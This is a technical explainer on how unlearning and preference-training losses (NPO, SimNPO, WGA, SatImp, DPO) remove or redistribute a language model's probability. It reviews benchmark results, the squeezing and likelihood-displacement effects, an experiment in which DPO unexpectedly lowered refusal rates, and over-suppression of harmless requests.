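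A language model meets few of these conditions. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and because they share a name and a life story, their internal representations probably overlap strongly. The representations also change during training, an answer consists of many tokens, and developers use AdamW, which partly cancels the shrinking of the gradients. The theorem also has no retain set, so it doesn't cover how much utility the model loses. Since a logarithm grows without bound, the theorem doesn't imply that NPO will converge.

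Zhang and colleagues relaxed some of the assumptions in an experiment on synthetic data, training a small classifier with 128 random features to forget 200 examples and retain 1,000. Most of the methods they compared came very close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. On the retained examples, the distance from the retrained model kept growing under gradient ascent, even with a retain loss. It leveled off under both NPO and DPO with a retain loss, so the stability isn't unique to NPO. In language models, the KL divergence from the original model on TOFU's forget set grew explosively under gradient ascent but leveled off at a moderate value under NPO.

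### The 2024 results on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran each method on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs (passes through the forget set) and averaged the results over five random seeds. They counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is fairly lenient because a model meets it when a statistical test on at most 300 questions fails to distinguish it from the retrained model.

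On the 1 percent task, NPO had nearly perfect forget quality, whether used alone or with a retain loss or a KL term, and some older methods also passed. On the 5 percent task, only the NPO methods passed. On the 10 percent task, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent, DPO and training on "I don't know" answers all failed there, with or without a retain loss.

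The older methods failed even though the comparison favored them. Zhang and colleagues scored every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which amounts to perfect early stopping. This scoring may explain why some of these methods passed the 1 percent task here but not in the original TOFU paper. On that task, gradient ascent's forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. A developer would have to stop near the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in where it occurs. Finding it by measuring forget quality requires a retrained model, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have. With NPO, forget quality reached a plateau after several epochs and stayed there, so the stopping point mattered much less.

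The retain loss also helped with forgetting. As Zhang and colleagues increased its weight relative to NPO from 0 to 5 on the 10 percent task, utility rose throughout, but forget quality rose only up to a weight of 2 and was lower at 5. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it, so the model resembles a retrained one, which writes a fluent but wrong biography. At a weight of 5, the forget loss may have had too little influence.

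The best weight for the retain loss depends on the size of the forget set. With its default weights, NPO with a retain loss passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05 when the forget set was 20 or 30 percent of the authors, but its forget quality was only about 0.001 at 50 percent. Raising the weight of the retain loss to 5 brought forget quality above the threshold at 50 percent, and a weight of 12 did so at 90 percent. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases.

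### SimNPO's objection to the reference model

NPO treats an answer as forgotten when its probability is low relative to its probability under the reference model, which is much higher for some answers than for others. Suppose one answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.09, and training makes both ten times less likely. NPO now gives them the same weight, although the first is still as likely as the second was at the start. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, call this reference model bias. They also point out that every example starts with a weight of 1, so NPO behaves much like gradient ascent during the first epoch.

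Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by the number of tokens in the answer, |y|:

SimNPO loss = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log π − γ ).

The constant γ sets an optional margin, which they normally leave at zero. The gradient is then the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

(1/|y|) · 2g^β / (1 + g^β), where g = π^(1/|y|).

Because g is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, SimNPO's push fades when the answer's typical token has become improbable in absolute terms. Training can therefore suppress a few tokens of a long answer and leave most of the push on the others in place. In the earlier example, five tokens of a 50-token answer became a thousand times less likely while the rest did not change, which reduced NPO's weight to 0.06 with β = 0.1. If every token began near certainty, SimNPO's fading factor would fall only from 1 to 0.67 with β = 1.

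It is less clear that SimNPO's fading factor improves the start of training. Before unlearning, the TOFU model gives its forget-set answers a length-normalized probability of about 0.99, so this factor is also close to 1 for nearly every answer. The answers' weights at that point differ mostly because of 1/|y|, which is smaller for long answers. Fan and colleagues tested this length weighting separately by letting β go to zero, which turns SimNPO into gradient ascent weighted by 1/|y|. That version still did better than GradDiff, so some of SimNPO's gain probably comes from correcting for length rather than from saturation.

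Fan and colleagues' evidence that NPO handles length badly can also be interpreted in two ways. On the 5 percent task, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. They conclude that NPO under-forgets short answers because training concentrates on long ones. But forget quality also drops when a model forgets too much, and NPO's weight fades later on short answers than on long ones, so the model may instead have over-forgotten the short answers.

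A more controlled test used a small GPT-2 model trained on sequences from artificial Markov chains, in which the correct probability of every next token is known. The forget sequences were 20 tokens long in one group and 5 in the other. To match a retrained model's forgetting of the short group, NPO had to degrade performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did. A second test left one forget group out of the original training, so the model had memorized only the other. NPO then forgot the two groups more unevenly than SimNPO did.

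On the 5 percent TOFU task with Llama-2-7B-chat, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79. Model utility fell only slightly, from 0.62 in the original model to 0.58 under SimNPO and 0.57 under NPO. One part of the utility score fell much more. On questions about the retained authors, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones dropped from 0.98 to 0.54 under SimNPO and to 0.47 under NPO. The combined score fell less because it also covers real authors and world facts, where the models lost little or even improved.

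Fan and colleagues also tested NPO and SimNPO on MUSE, a benchmark for making models forget news articles and the Harry Potter books. On the books, both methods reduced the score for knowledge that should be forgotten to zero, while a retrained model scored 28.9. The score for knowledge that should be kept fell from 67.0 to 48.3 under SimNPO and to 23.7 under NPO. On the news articles, neither method removed enough knowledge. The score for knowledge that should be forgotten fell from 62.9 to 44.8 under SimNPO and to 56.9 under NPO, compared with 33.3 for a retrained model.

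### Measuring the effect of each step

Scores at the end of training don't show when the damage happened. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced the gradient effect, or G-effect, which is the dot product of two gradients:

G-effect = ∇R(D) · ∇L.

L is the unlearning loss and R(D) is the ordinary prediction loss on some data D. A small training step moves the weights against ∇L, so it changes R(D) by about −η times the G-effect. A negative G-effect means the step makes the model worse at predicting D. The developer wants the G-effect to be negative on the forget set and zero or more on everything else.

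Wang and colleagues computed the G-effect over about 60 steps of training Llama-2-7B to forget 5 percent of the TOFU author profiles. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set reached about −350,000, and the value on the retained data followed nearly the same path. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. The values later returned toward zero, which means that further steps did less additional harm, not that the model recovered. The damage was greatest in the early layers, which Wang and colleagues suggest hold more general knowledge.

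NPO's effects were far smaller on both kinds of data, and its average weight dropped quickly from 1 toward 0. Wang and colleagues found that NPO tended to give large weights to examples where a gradient-ascent step would hardly hurt performance on the retained data. But many of these examples also contributed little to forgetting, so NPO protected the model partly by favoring the wrong examples. Computing the weight separately for each token helped. Wang and colleagues also proposed the p^α weight described earlier and named the method weighted gradient ascent (WGA).

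All of the unlearning losses studied in the paper harmed performance on the retained data. Even a small negative G-effect adds up over many steps, so the paper still recommends an extra term to protect retained behavior. A KL penalty against the original model protected it better than cross-entropy on the retained answers.

### Saturation weights and importance weights

Yang and colleagues compared their saturation weights, which shrink as the model forgets, with their fixed importance weights, which favor hand-marked tokens. They measured extraction strength, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model can still reproduce more of an answer. On the 1 percent task with saturation weights, Llama-2-7B scored 0.39 on answers it was meant to retain and 0.057 on answers it was meant to forget. With importance weights, it scored 0.41 and 0.092. By these scores, the model retained more with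 importance weights and forgot more with saturation weights, which is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues conclude. The scores for the smaller Phi-1.5 model show the same pattern. Multiplying the two weights gave Llama-2-7B the highest retained score, 0.43, and a forgotten score of 0.065.

Marking tokens by hand is slow, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. The tokens that people had marked tended to be ones the model found improbable, which suggested (1 − p)^β as an automatic importance weight. Their combined method, SatImp, multiplies the gradient-ascent step on each token by

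p^β₁ · (1 − p)^β₂, with β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1 in the TOFU experiments.

This weight peaks at p = 0.83. It falls to about a quarter of its peak at p = 0.5 and to roughly a ten-thousandth at p = 0.1. SatImp therefore saturates much faster than unlikelihood training, whose push fades only in proportion to p.

Both papers report extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on the task of forgetting 10 percent of the authors. Each cell gives the score on retained answers, which should be high, followed by the score on forgotten answers, which should be low.

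| Loss | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.21 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.64 / 0.10 |
| NPO with token-wise weights | 0.45 / 0.02 | – |
| SimNPO | – | 0.60 / 0.17 |
| WGA | 0.66 / 0.03 | 0.65 / 0.003 |
| SatImp | – | 0.67 / 0.01 |

WGA looks good in both columns, but NPO's retained score is five times higher in one paper than in the other. Wang and colleagues protected retained behavior with a KL term, while Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy on the retained answers. The papers probably also tuned NPO differently. A results table from one paper is therefore weak evidence that NPO is better or worse than another loss.

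Forget quality varies even more. On the 5 percent task with Llama-2-7B, NPO scored 0.79 in the SimNPO paper, 0.05 in the paper that proposed SatImp and about 0.00005 in the G-effect paper. SimNPO scored 0.99 in its own paper but 0.0001 in the SatImp paper. Different goals may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues aim to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, and Yang and colleagues consider forget quality unsuitable for judging unlearning. SatImp's forget quality on the 10 percent task was 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, about as low as before any unlearning. Since the model could hardly reproduce the forgotten answers any more, Yang and colleagues interpret this as forgetting more than the retrained model. On that interpretation, SatImp succeeds for a developer who wants the behavior never to occur, but not for one who wants the baseline, because the model has gone from remembering more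 than the retrained model to remembering less.

### Comparisons in 2026

Researchers now compare these losses mostly through *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which provides a shared repository of methods, benchmarks and metrics and makes it easier to run older losses under the same conditions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) takes GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, WGA and SatImp from it as baselines, and *TULIP* (2026) compares against GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO with the same retain loss for all three. Gradient ascent is still used mainly as a reference point. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* reports that gradient ascent destroyed utility within tens of steps and excludes it from its main panel of fourteen methods, nine of which are NPO, SimNPO or other variants of NPO.

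All fourteen methods in that panel failed the 0.05 standard on the 10 percent task with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, and the best reached about 0.001. NPO removed more than SimNPO but left the model with lower utility (0.30 versus 0.59). The success that Zhang and colleagues reported at 10 percent in 2024 evidently does not extend to every model and configuration.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, compared eleven methods by checking which new names and facts appear in the models' answers. They scored forgetting and retention from 0 to 1, where higher is better. On the 10 percent TOFU task with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, WGA scored 0.98 on both, and SatImp scored 0.92 on forgetting and 0.99 on retention. NPO and SimNPO scored nearly as high on forgetting, at 0.87 and 0.89, but only about 0.60 on retention. GradDiff scored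 0.97 on forgetting and 0.02 on retention. On MUSE's news articles, however, NPO had the best forgetting score of these five, 0.91, while WGA and SatImp scored below 0.60. None of the eleven methods met all of the paper's criteria, which also cover whether outsiders can detect the unlearning and whether the provider can demonstrate it.

The differences are larger when developers have no retain data. *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on forget data alone and tested them on hazardous biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, knowledge of the Harry Potter books, and the general-knowledge test MMLU. WMDP and MMLU are multiple-choice tests with four options, so guessing scores about 25. The two MMLU columns differ because the experiments used different models.

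| Loss | Biology (lower is better) | MMLU after biology | Harry Potter (lower is better) | MMLU after Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 58.1 | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| WGA | 24.6 | 23.3 | 2.1 | 50.4 |
| SatImp | 24.3 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 | 2.3 | 52.2 |

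NPO barely changed the biology score, which fits the criticism in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) that its unlearning is weak enough to leave unwanted knowledge in place. WGA and SatImp did remove the biology knowledge, but like gradient ascent, they reduced MMLU to about the level of guessing. A loss whose gradient fades can therefore still cause collapse. The gradient fades only as the forget text becomes improbable, and by then the model may already have lost much else, especially if it is trained without a retain loss.

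The CALIBURN loss is another saturating version of gradient ascent. It replaces NPO's reference probability with one minus the model's own current probability for the token, which gives each token a weight of

β · p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β).

Yang, Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of this design by training on 132 short questions and answers about Harry Potter. The full loss cut the knowledge score from 40.0 to 0.7. The score fell only to 21.2 when a fixed reference model replaced the moving one, and only to 35.0 when a single weight was used for the whole answer. MMLU stayed between 59 and 61 in all three cases. Weighting each token separately therefore mattered even more than removing the fixed reference model, which agrees with the G-effect analysis of NPO.

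Some newer losses switch the push off completely. *BLADE* (2026) measures the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, which is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Its forget loss is

average over positions of max(0, τ · H_max − H(p_t)),

where H(p_t) is the entropy at position t, H_max is the highest possible entropy, and τ is a fraction that the developer chooses. Once the entropy at a position reaches the threshold, the gradient there is exactly zero, whereas NPO's only becomes small. The loss needs no reference model, but the developer has to decide how uncertain the model should be. A retrained model would still be confident about much of the wording of an answer, so a threshold that applies equally to every position can push those tokens well past the baseline.

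## Where the removed probability goes

A model's probabilities for the next token add up to one, so any probability that training takes from one token must go to others. Gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and NPO don't specify which tokens gain it, so that depends on the model's current predictions and internal representations. The probability can end up on a repeated word, on a false statement or, as happened in one experiment with refusals, on the behavior the developers wanted to prevent.

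### A step against one word

This example uses the earlier four-word vocabulary for continuing "So long and thanks for" and applies one gradient-ascent step of size 1 against "that", the least likely word. The step reverses the earlier training step, so every other word's logit rises by the word's own probability. The last column shows the same kind of step against "all", the most likely word.

| Next word | Before | After a step against "that" | After a step against "all" |
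|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The step against "that" also makes "your" less likely. "That" loses 5.7 percentage points and "your" loses 2.1, and 6.8 of those 7.8 points go to "all". If the other words had shared the probability removed from "that" in proportion to their own probabilities, "your" would have risen to 0.16. The step against "all" makes the other three words more likely.

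When the logits change slightly, a token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the probability-weighted average change of all the logits. For a step of size η against a token with probability p, that average is η(S − p), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens. Every other token's logit rises by η times that token's probability, so the token becomes more likely only if its probability is greater than S − p.

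In the example, S is 0.33. For the step against "that", the threshold is 0.25, so "all" and "the", which are above it, gain probability, and "your", which is below it, loses probability. For the step against "all", the threshold is negative, so every other word gains. Language models often put much more of the probability on one token than in this example. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, S is at least 0.81, and a step against a rare token lowers the probability of every token except the top one.

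### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they prove that a downward step on one label always makes that label less likely and the most likely remaining label more likely. They also describe the effect as stronger when the model is already confident and the suppressed label is already rare, which agrees with the threshold above.

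To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of reply, including the preferred and rejected replies, paraphrases of both, unrelated sentences and random words. None of these became more likely during DPO. The loss kept decreasing because the probability of the preferred reply fell more slowly than that of the rejected one.

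Ren and Sutherland found the missing probability by measuring, at each position of the preferred reply, how much probability the model gave to its top choice. The summed log-probability of these top choices rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, a larger rise than ordinary fine-tuning had produced for the preferred reply itself (−130 to −90). The top choices don't necessarily form a sensible sentence, because the model predicts each one from the preferred reply up to that point. They can also change during training. The measurement therefore shows that the predictions became more concentrated, but not that one particular reply absorbed the probability.

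Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains the fall in the preferred reply's probability as the sum of several effects. Training on the pair itself raises that probability strongly, although lowering the probability of the paired rejected reply reduces it a little. Lowering the probability of every other rejected reply in the dataset also reduces it slightly. Each of these reductions is small, but there are thousands of them, and they grow stronger as the rejected replies become less probable. Off-policy data makes the problem worse from the start, because a model usually gives low probability to text that someone else wrote.

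### When the preferred answer falls

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the preference loss improves. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

Each run of their simplest experiment uses a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and answers that are one token long. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred token, they trained each model with DPO and averaged the results over ten prompts. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered "Sure"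 from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. When the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", "Yes" dropped even further, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

This happens because a token's logit is the dot product of the token's own vector with a hidden vector that the network computes from the text so far. DPO on "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose, as a gross simplification, that the token vectors differ only along a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction "No" minus "Never" is then +1, toward agreement. Moving the hidden vector one unit in that direction changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", which lowers the loss, but the only logit that rises is that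 of "Yes".

Training also changes the token vectors, which directly raises the probability of "No". Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability rises less, or falls more, the more its vector resembles the rejected token's vector and the more the vectors of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

For longer answers, the hidden vectors matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

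CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖².

If H⁺ is (3, 1), a similar rejected answer with H⁻ = (3.5, 1) scores 1.5, and a dissimilar one with H⁻ = (1, 3) scores −4. A higher score predicts a larger drop in the preferred answer's probability. In the theory, each pair of hidden vectors has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to 1, because most were positive in practice.

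The simplification held up in a test on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits separating the two answers nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted the result.

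### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two safety-trained models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals. Each model wrote two replies to each request, and a judge model labeled each reply as a refusal or not. If only one reply was a refusal, it was the preferred one. If both had the same label, the preferred reply was the one a reward model scored higher. The researchers trained each model with DPO on 85 percent of its pairs.

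On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

Because the models already refused most of these requests, both replies in the pair were refusals for more than 70 percent of them. In those cases, training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to the other, much as it had lowered "Never" relative to "No", and both refusals lost probability to replies that complied. The models had generated the replies themselves, so using on-policy data did not prevent the failure.

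Length-adjusted CHES scores tended to be highest for pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals. Without the adjustment, long rejected answers score high regardless of content, because hidden vectors mostly point in similar directions. Training on either kind of pair alone reproduced the drop in refusals. The result for two non-refusals is less surprising, since both replies comply with the request.

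When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15 percent also raised it, but when they kept more, the rate fell again. Adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred replies also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. A developer without access to hidden vectors could probably get part of the benefit by discarding pairs in which both replies are refusals.

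### Does squeezing explain displacement?

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for one phenomenon. A good objection is that DPO pushes the preferred answer up while pushing the rejected one down, and in a single context the side effects of the two pushes cancel.

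The four-word example shows the cancellation. Suppose "your" is the preferred word and "that" is the rejected one, with pushes of size 1. The upward push on "your" lowers the logits of "all" and "the" by their probabilities, and the downward push on "that" raises them by the same amounts, so these two logits don't change. The logit of "your" rises by 1, and the logit of "that" falls by 1. The probability of "your" rises from 0.15 to 0.33, while the probabilities of "all" and "the" both shrink by 17 percent, so no probability is squeezed toward the top word.

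Ren accepts this calculation and credits Razin and colleagues with noting that a one-step analysis of squeezing is insufficient, but argues that the two pushes rarely share a context for long. If the preferred reply begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model is soon predicting each reply's next word from different preceding text. A downward push late in the rejected reply then has no upward push in the same context to cancel it, and the squeezing adds up over the rest of the reply.

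Ren tested this with an artificial language of 16 tokens in which each prediction depends only on the previous token. The preferred and rejected sequences were random and equally long. The model's predictions became flatter with upward pushes alone and more peaked with upward and downward pushes of equal strength. This confirms that paired pushes need not cancel over a sequence. But the model had fixed features and its tokens had no meaning, so the test can't show how much of the displacement in a real language model comes from squeezing.

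Squeezing also can't be the whole explanation, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with one prompt and one-token answers. The context is identical there, so the cancellation should be complete. But the calculation ignores that training moves the hidden vector, which shifts the logits of all the other tokens.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of an answer similar in meaning, and lowered the probability of the rejected one. A step on many pairs at once lowered the probability of many of the preferred answers. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between answers, which let the update for one pair affect another. The result fits Ren's account of many small pushes and an explanation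 based on shared representations equally well.

Both mechanisms probably operate. Similar representations explain why a preferred answer can lose probability even in isolation, and why that probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. Squeezing explains why predictions become more concentrated on whatever was already likely, including in contexts unrelated to the pair. Filtering out pairs with similar representations addresses the first mechanism more directly than it addresses squeezing. Ren also discusses displacement in group-based reinforcement learning, where training compares several replies to one prompt.

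### What collateral outputs look like

Collateral output is text that nobody trained the model to produce, and that appears because the probability removed from other text has to be redistributed. Repetition is the most visible kind. After DPO, one of Ren's models repeatedly generated thanks to the user and requests to do things for them in the future. Another generated some advice about calf exercises, then a long series of questions that all began "What if it makes you". Squeezing may explain the repetition, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to its top choice has little chance of leaving a loop.

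Unlearning can produce stranger text. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), Ji, Liu and colleagues used gradient ascent with a KL term to make a model forget a document about Isaac Newton. They then asked it where and when three people were born, including Aristotle, who was covered by the retain documents, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who was not.

| Training | Newton | Aristotle | Hinton |
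|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| After epoch 5 | says it can't know | correct | says it doesn't know |
| After epoch 10 | "Sorry", then "Christmas" repeated | correct year, then "Christmas" repeated | "I apologize", then "Christmas" repeated |

After five epochs, a developer who asked the model only about Newton and Aristotle might have thought the training had succeeded. But the model's answer about Hinton already showed the spillover, and after ten epochs even the retained answer had broken down.

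The repeated word comes from the answer the model was supposed to forget, which gave Newton's birthday as Christmas Day. Gradient ascent lowered the word's probability where it occurred in the forget document, but the loss did not control how likely the word was after "Sorry" or after a date in Aristotle's life. Ji and colleagues blame the nonsense on the forget loss, which has no limit.

Their alternative, ULD, avoids gradient ascent. They train a small assistant model to memorize the forget documents and to give every token equal probability on the retain documents. They then subtract a multiple of the assistant's logits from the original model's. Where the assistant gives every token equal probability, the subtraction doesn't change the original model's probabilities. On the TOFU task of forgetting 10 percent of the authors, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.52 and kept model utility at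 0.62, the same as before unlearning. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.29 on forget quality and 0.53 on model utility.

ULD kept the answers about Aristotle and Hinton correct throughout, but after ten epochs the model's answer about Newton was that he was a fictional character. The method lowers the probability of the true answer without specifying a replacement, and here the model produced a fluent falsehood. That may be worse for a developer than "Christmas Christmas", because a developer would notice gibberish immediately but might overlook a fluent false sentence. The compliant replies in the refusal experiment were also fluent, and only a judge that checked for refusals detected them.

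### Tests of remedies

Ren and Sutherland propose a method called "extend", which applies ordinary fine-tuning to both replies in each pair, including the rejected one, and then runs DPO as usual. The rejected reply is no longer rare when DPO begins to lower its probability, so the squeeze is weaker. Other replies did lose probability more slowly. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the resulting model to one trained in the standard way.

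| DPO epochs | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The gain is clear with one judge and modest with the other, and some replies still degenerated into repetition. The method is also awkward for safety training. Ren warns that it is risky when the rejected text is sensitive or inappropriate, because the later suppression may not fully undo what the model learned from that text.

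Kim and colleagues improved the data instead. They had the model write several replies to each prompt in UltraFeedback and replaced the preferred reply with the one a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model. After two rounds, the model won 58.6 percent of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. These comparisons measure the quality of the replies, so they don't show whether the probability of the preferred replies in the training data stopped falling.

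Luo and colleagues changed the optimizer. They show that pushing a reply's probability down makes errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Sharpness-aware minimization counteracts this by computing each update at slightly shifted weights, where the loss is higher. Their version shifts only the output layer, so it adds almost no computation. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it made the preferred replies more likely and kept the model's most confident reply from becoming more likely. It also made the probability of the rejected replies fall more slowly, which is reasonable when a rejected reply is merely worse than the preferred one, but less attractive when the aim is to eliminate it.

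The most common remedy is to add a cross-entropy term on the preferred reply. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings, using DPO averaged over the length of each reply plus this term, with eight random seeds. The remedy worked, in that the preferred replies stayed about as likely as before. More than 96 percent of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected replies came from the rejected replies, whose tokens became on average about a million times less likely.

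Displacement of the preferred replies was therefore largely absent, but accuracy still fell sharply on one of three test tasks. It fell by 30 points for sorting questions into five categories and by 3.5 points for writing tool calls, and it barely changed for extracting fields from a filing. The preference pairs contained no examples of the sorting task, and the probability of its correct answers fell to about a quarter per token. Keeping the preferred replies probable evidently doesn't protect everything else. Yuan did not run the same training without the cross-entropy term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

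### What a fading push changes

For a loss that depends only on one token's probability, saturation changes the size of each step on the logits but not its direction. If the steps are small, gradient ascent, unlikelihood training and NPO therefore all take the model through the same series of distributions. Once "that" has fallen to 2 percent, the other three words have the same probabilities whichever loss the developer chose, so saturation doesn't improve where the removed probability goes.

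The saturating loss limits how far the squeezing goes. After three gradient-ascent steps of size 1 against "that", the word's probability has fallen to 0.001 and that of "all" has risen to 0.65. Seven more steps remove almost no probability from "that", but they raise "all" to 0.998 by taking probability from "the" and "your". After ten steps of unlikelihood training, "that" is at 0.04 and "all" is at 0.49. The saturating loss mainly avoids the late steps, which cause most of the squeezing and barely reduce the probability of "that". In a full model, it should also reduce the small squeezing effects that already-suppressed examples have on other prompts.

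DPO gives less of this protection because its push depends on the gap between the two answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, traces squeezing to rejected answers that the model can already rule out easily. It finds that DPO's weight on these answers, which shrinks as the gap grows, often doesn't shrink enough to remove their effect.

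DPO's weight can also fade too late to prevent damage. In Yuan's experiment, most of the loss in accuracy on the sorting task occurred while the scaled gap between preferred and rejected replies grew from 1 to 3. Over that range, the weight fell from 0.27 to 0.05, after starting at 0.5. By the end of training, the gap was about 7 and the weight about 0.001.

Displacement through similar representations begins at the first training step, when a saturating loss's gradient is still at full strength. Training toward a fixed gap between the two answers' log-probabilities doesn't reliably prevent it either, because both can fall a long way while the gap stays on target. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with IPO, a variant of DPO whose squared loss aims for such a gap, and found similar displacement.

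## When suppression spreads to harmless requests

Training a model to refuse "How do I kill my neighbor?" can also make it refuse "How do I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to close a program. This is over-suppression, the loss of harmless behavior or knowledge that resembles what the developer trained away. A model that over-suppresses can still be good at everything else. Collapse, which gradient ascent caused on TOFU, makes a model worse even at tasks unrelated to the training data. Over-suppression also differs from an anti-behavior. A model that over-suppresses flattery stops praising good work, while a model with the corresponding anti-behavior criticizes it.

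A broad test such as MMLU detects collapse easily but can miss over-suppression, because few of its questions resemble the text that training targeted.

### Two requests with the same alarming word

Developers often teach refusals by training a model to imitate examples, using a loss that saturates. As the model learns to refuse in a given example, that example changes the weights less and less. But the changes already made also affect other requests, so the model learns something more like a rule for when to refuse. A small loss on the examples doesn't show how far that rule extends.

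A toy model with two features illustrates this. It refuses with probability σ(z), where z is −2, plus a if the request contains an alarming word, plus h if its aim is harmful. Both a and h start at zero, so the model initially refuses 12 percent of all requests. The neighbor request has both features, and the process request has only the alarming word. The table shows the refusal rates after 200 training steps of size 1. When training includes the process request, its target is always a helpful answer.

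| Requests in training | Loss on the neighbor request | Refusal rate, neighbor | Refusal rate, process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor only | Imitation of a refusal | over 99% | 88% |
| Neighbor only | Gradient ascent on the harmful answer | over 99% | over 99% |
| Both | Imitation of a refusal | 99% | 1.5% |
| Both | Gradient ascent on the harmful answer | over 99% | 99% |

In the first row, training raises a and h equally because raising either one makes the refusal more likely. By the end, the loss on the neighbor request is almost zero, but the model refuses most requests about Python processes, though it never trained on one. Adding the process request to the training data fixes this under imitation, because the model can fit both examples only by relying on h.

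Adding the harmless process request fails under gradient ascent. The neighbor request pushes a up by almost 1 at every step, while the process request pushes it down only by the model's probability of refusing that request, which is always below 1. Counting the process request twice would hold its refusal rate at about 50 percent, and holding it at 1 percent would require a weight of 100. So in this example, contrasting data works only if the push from the harmful request fades or the harmless request has a very large weight.

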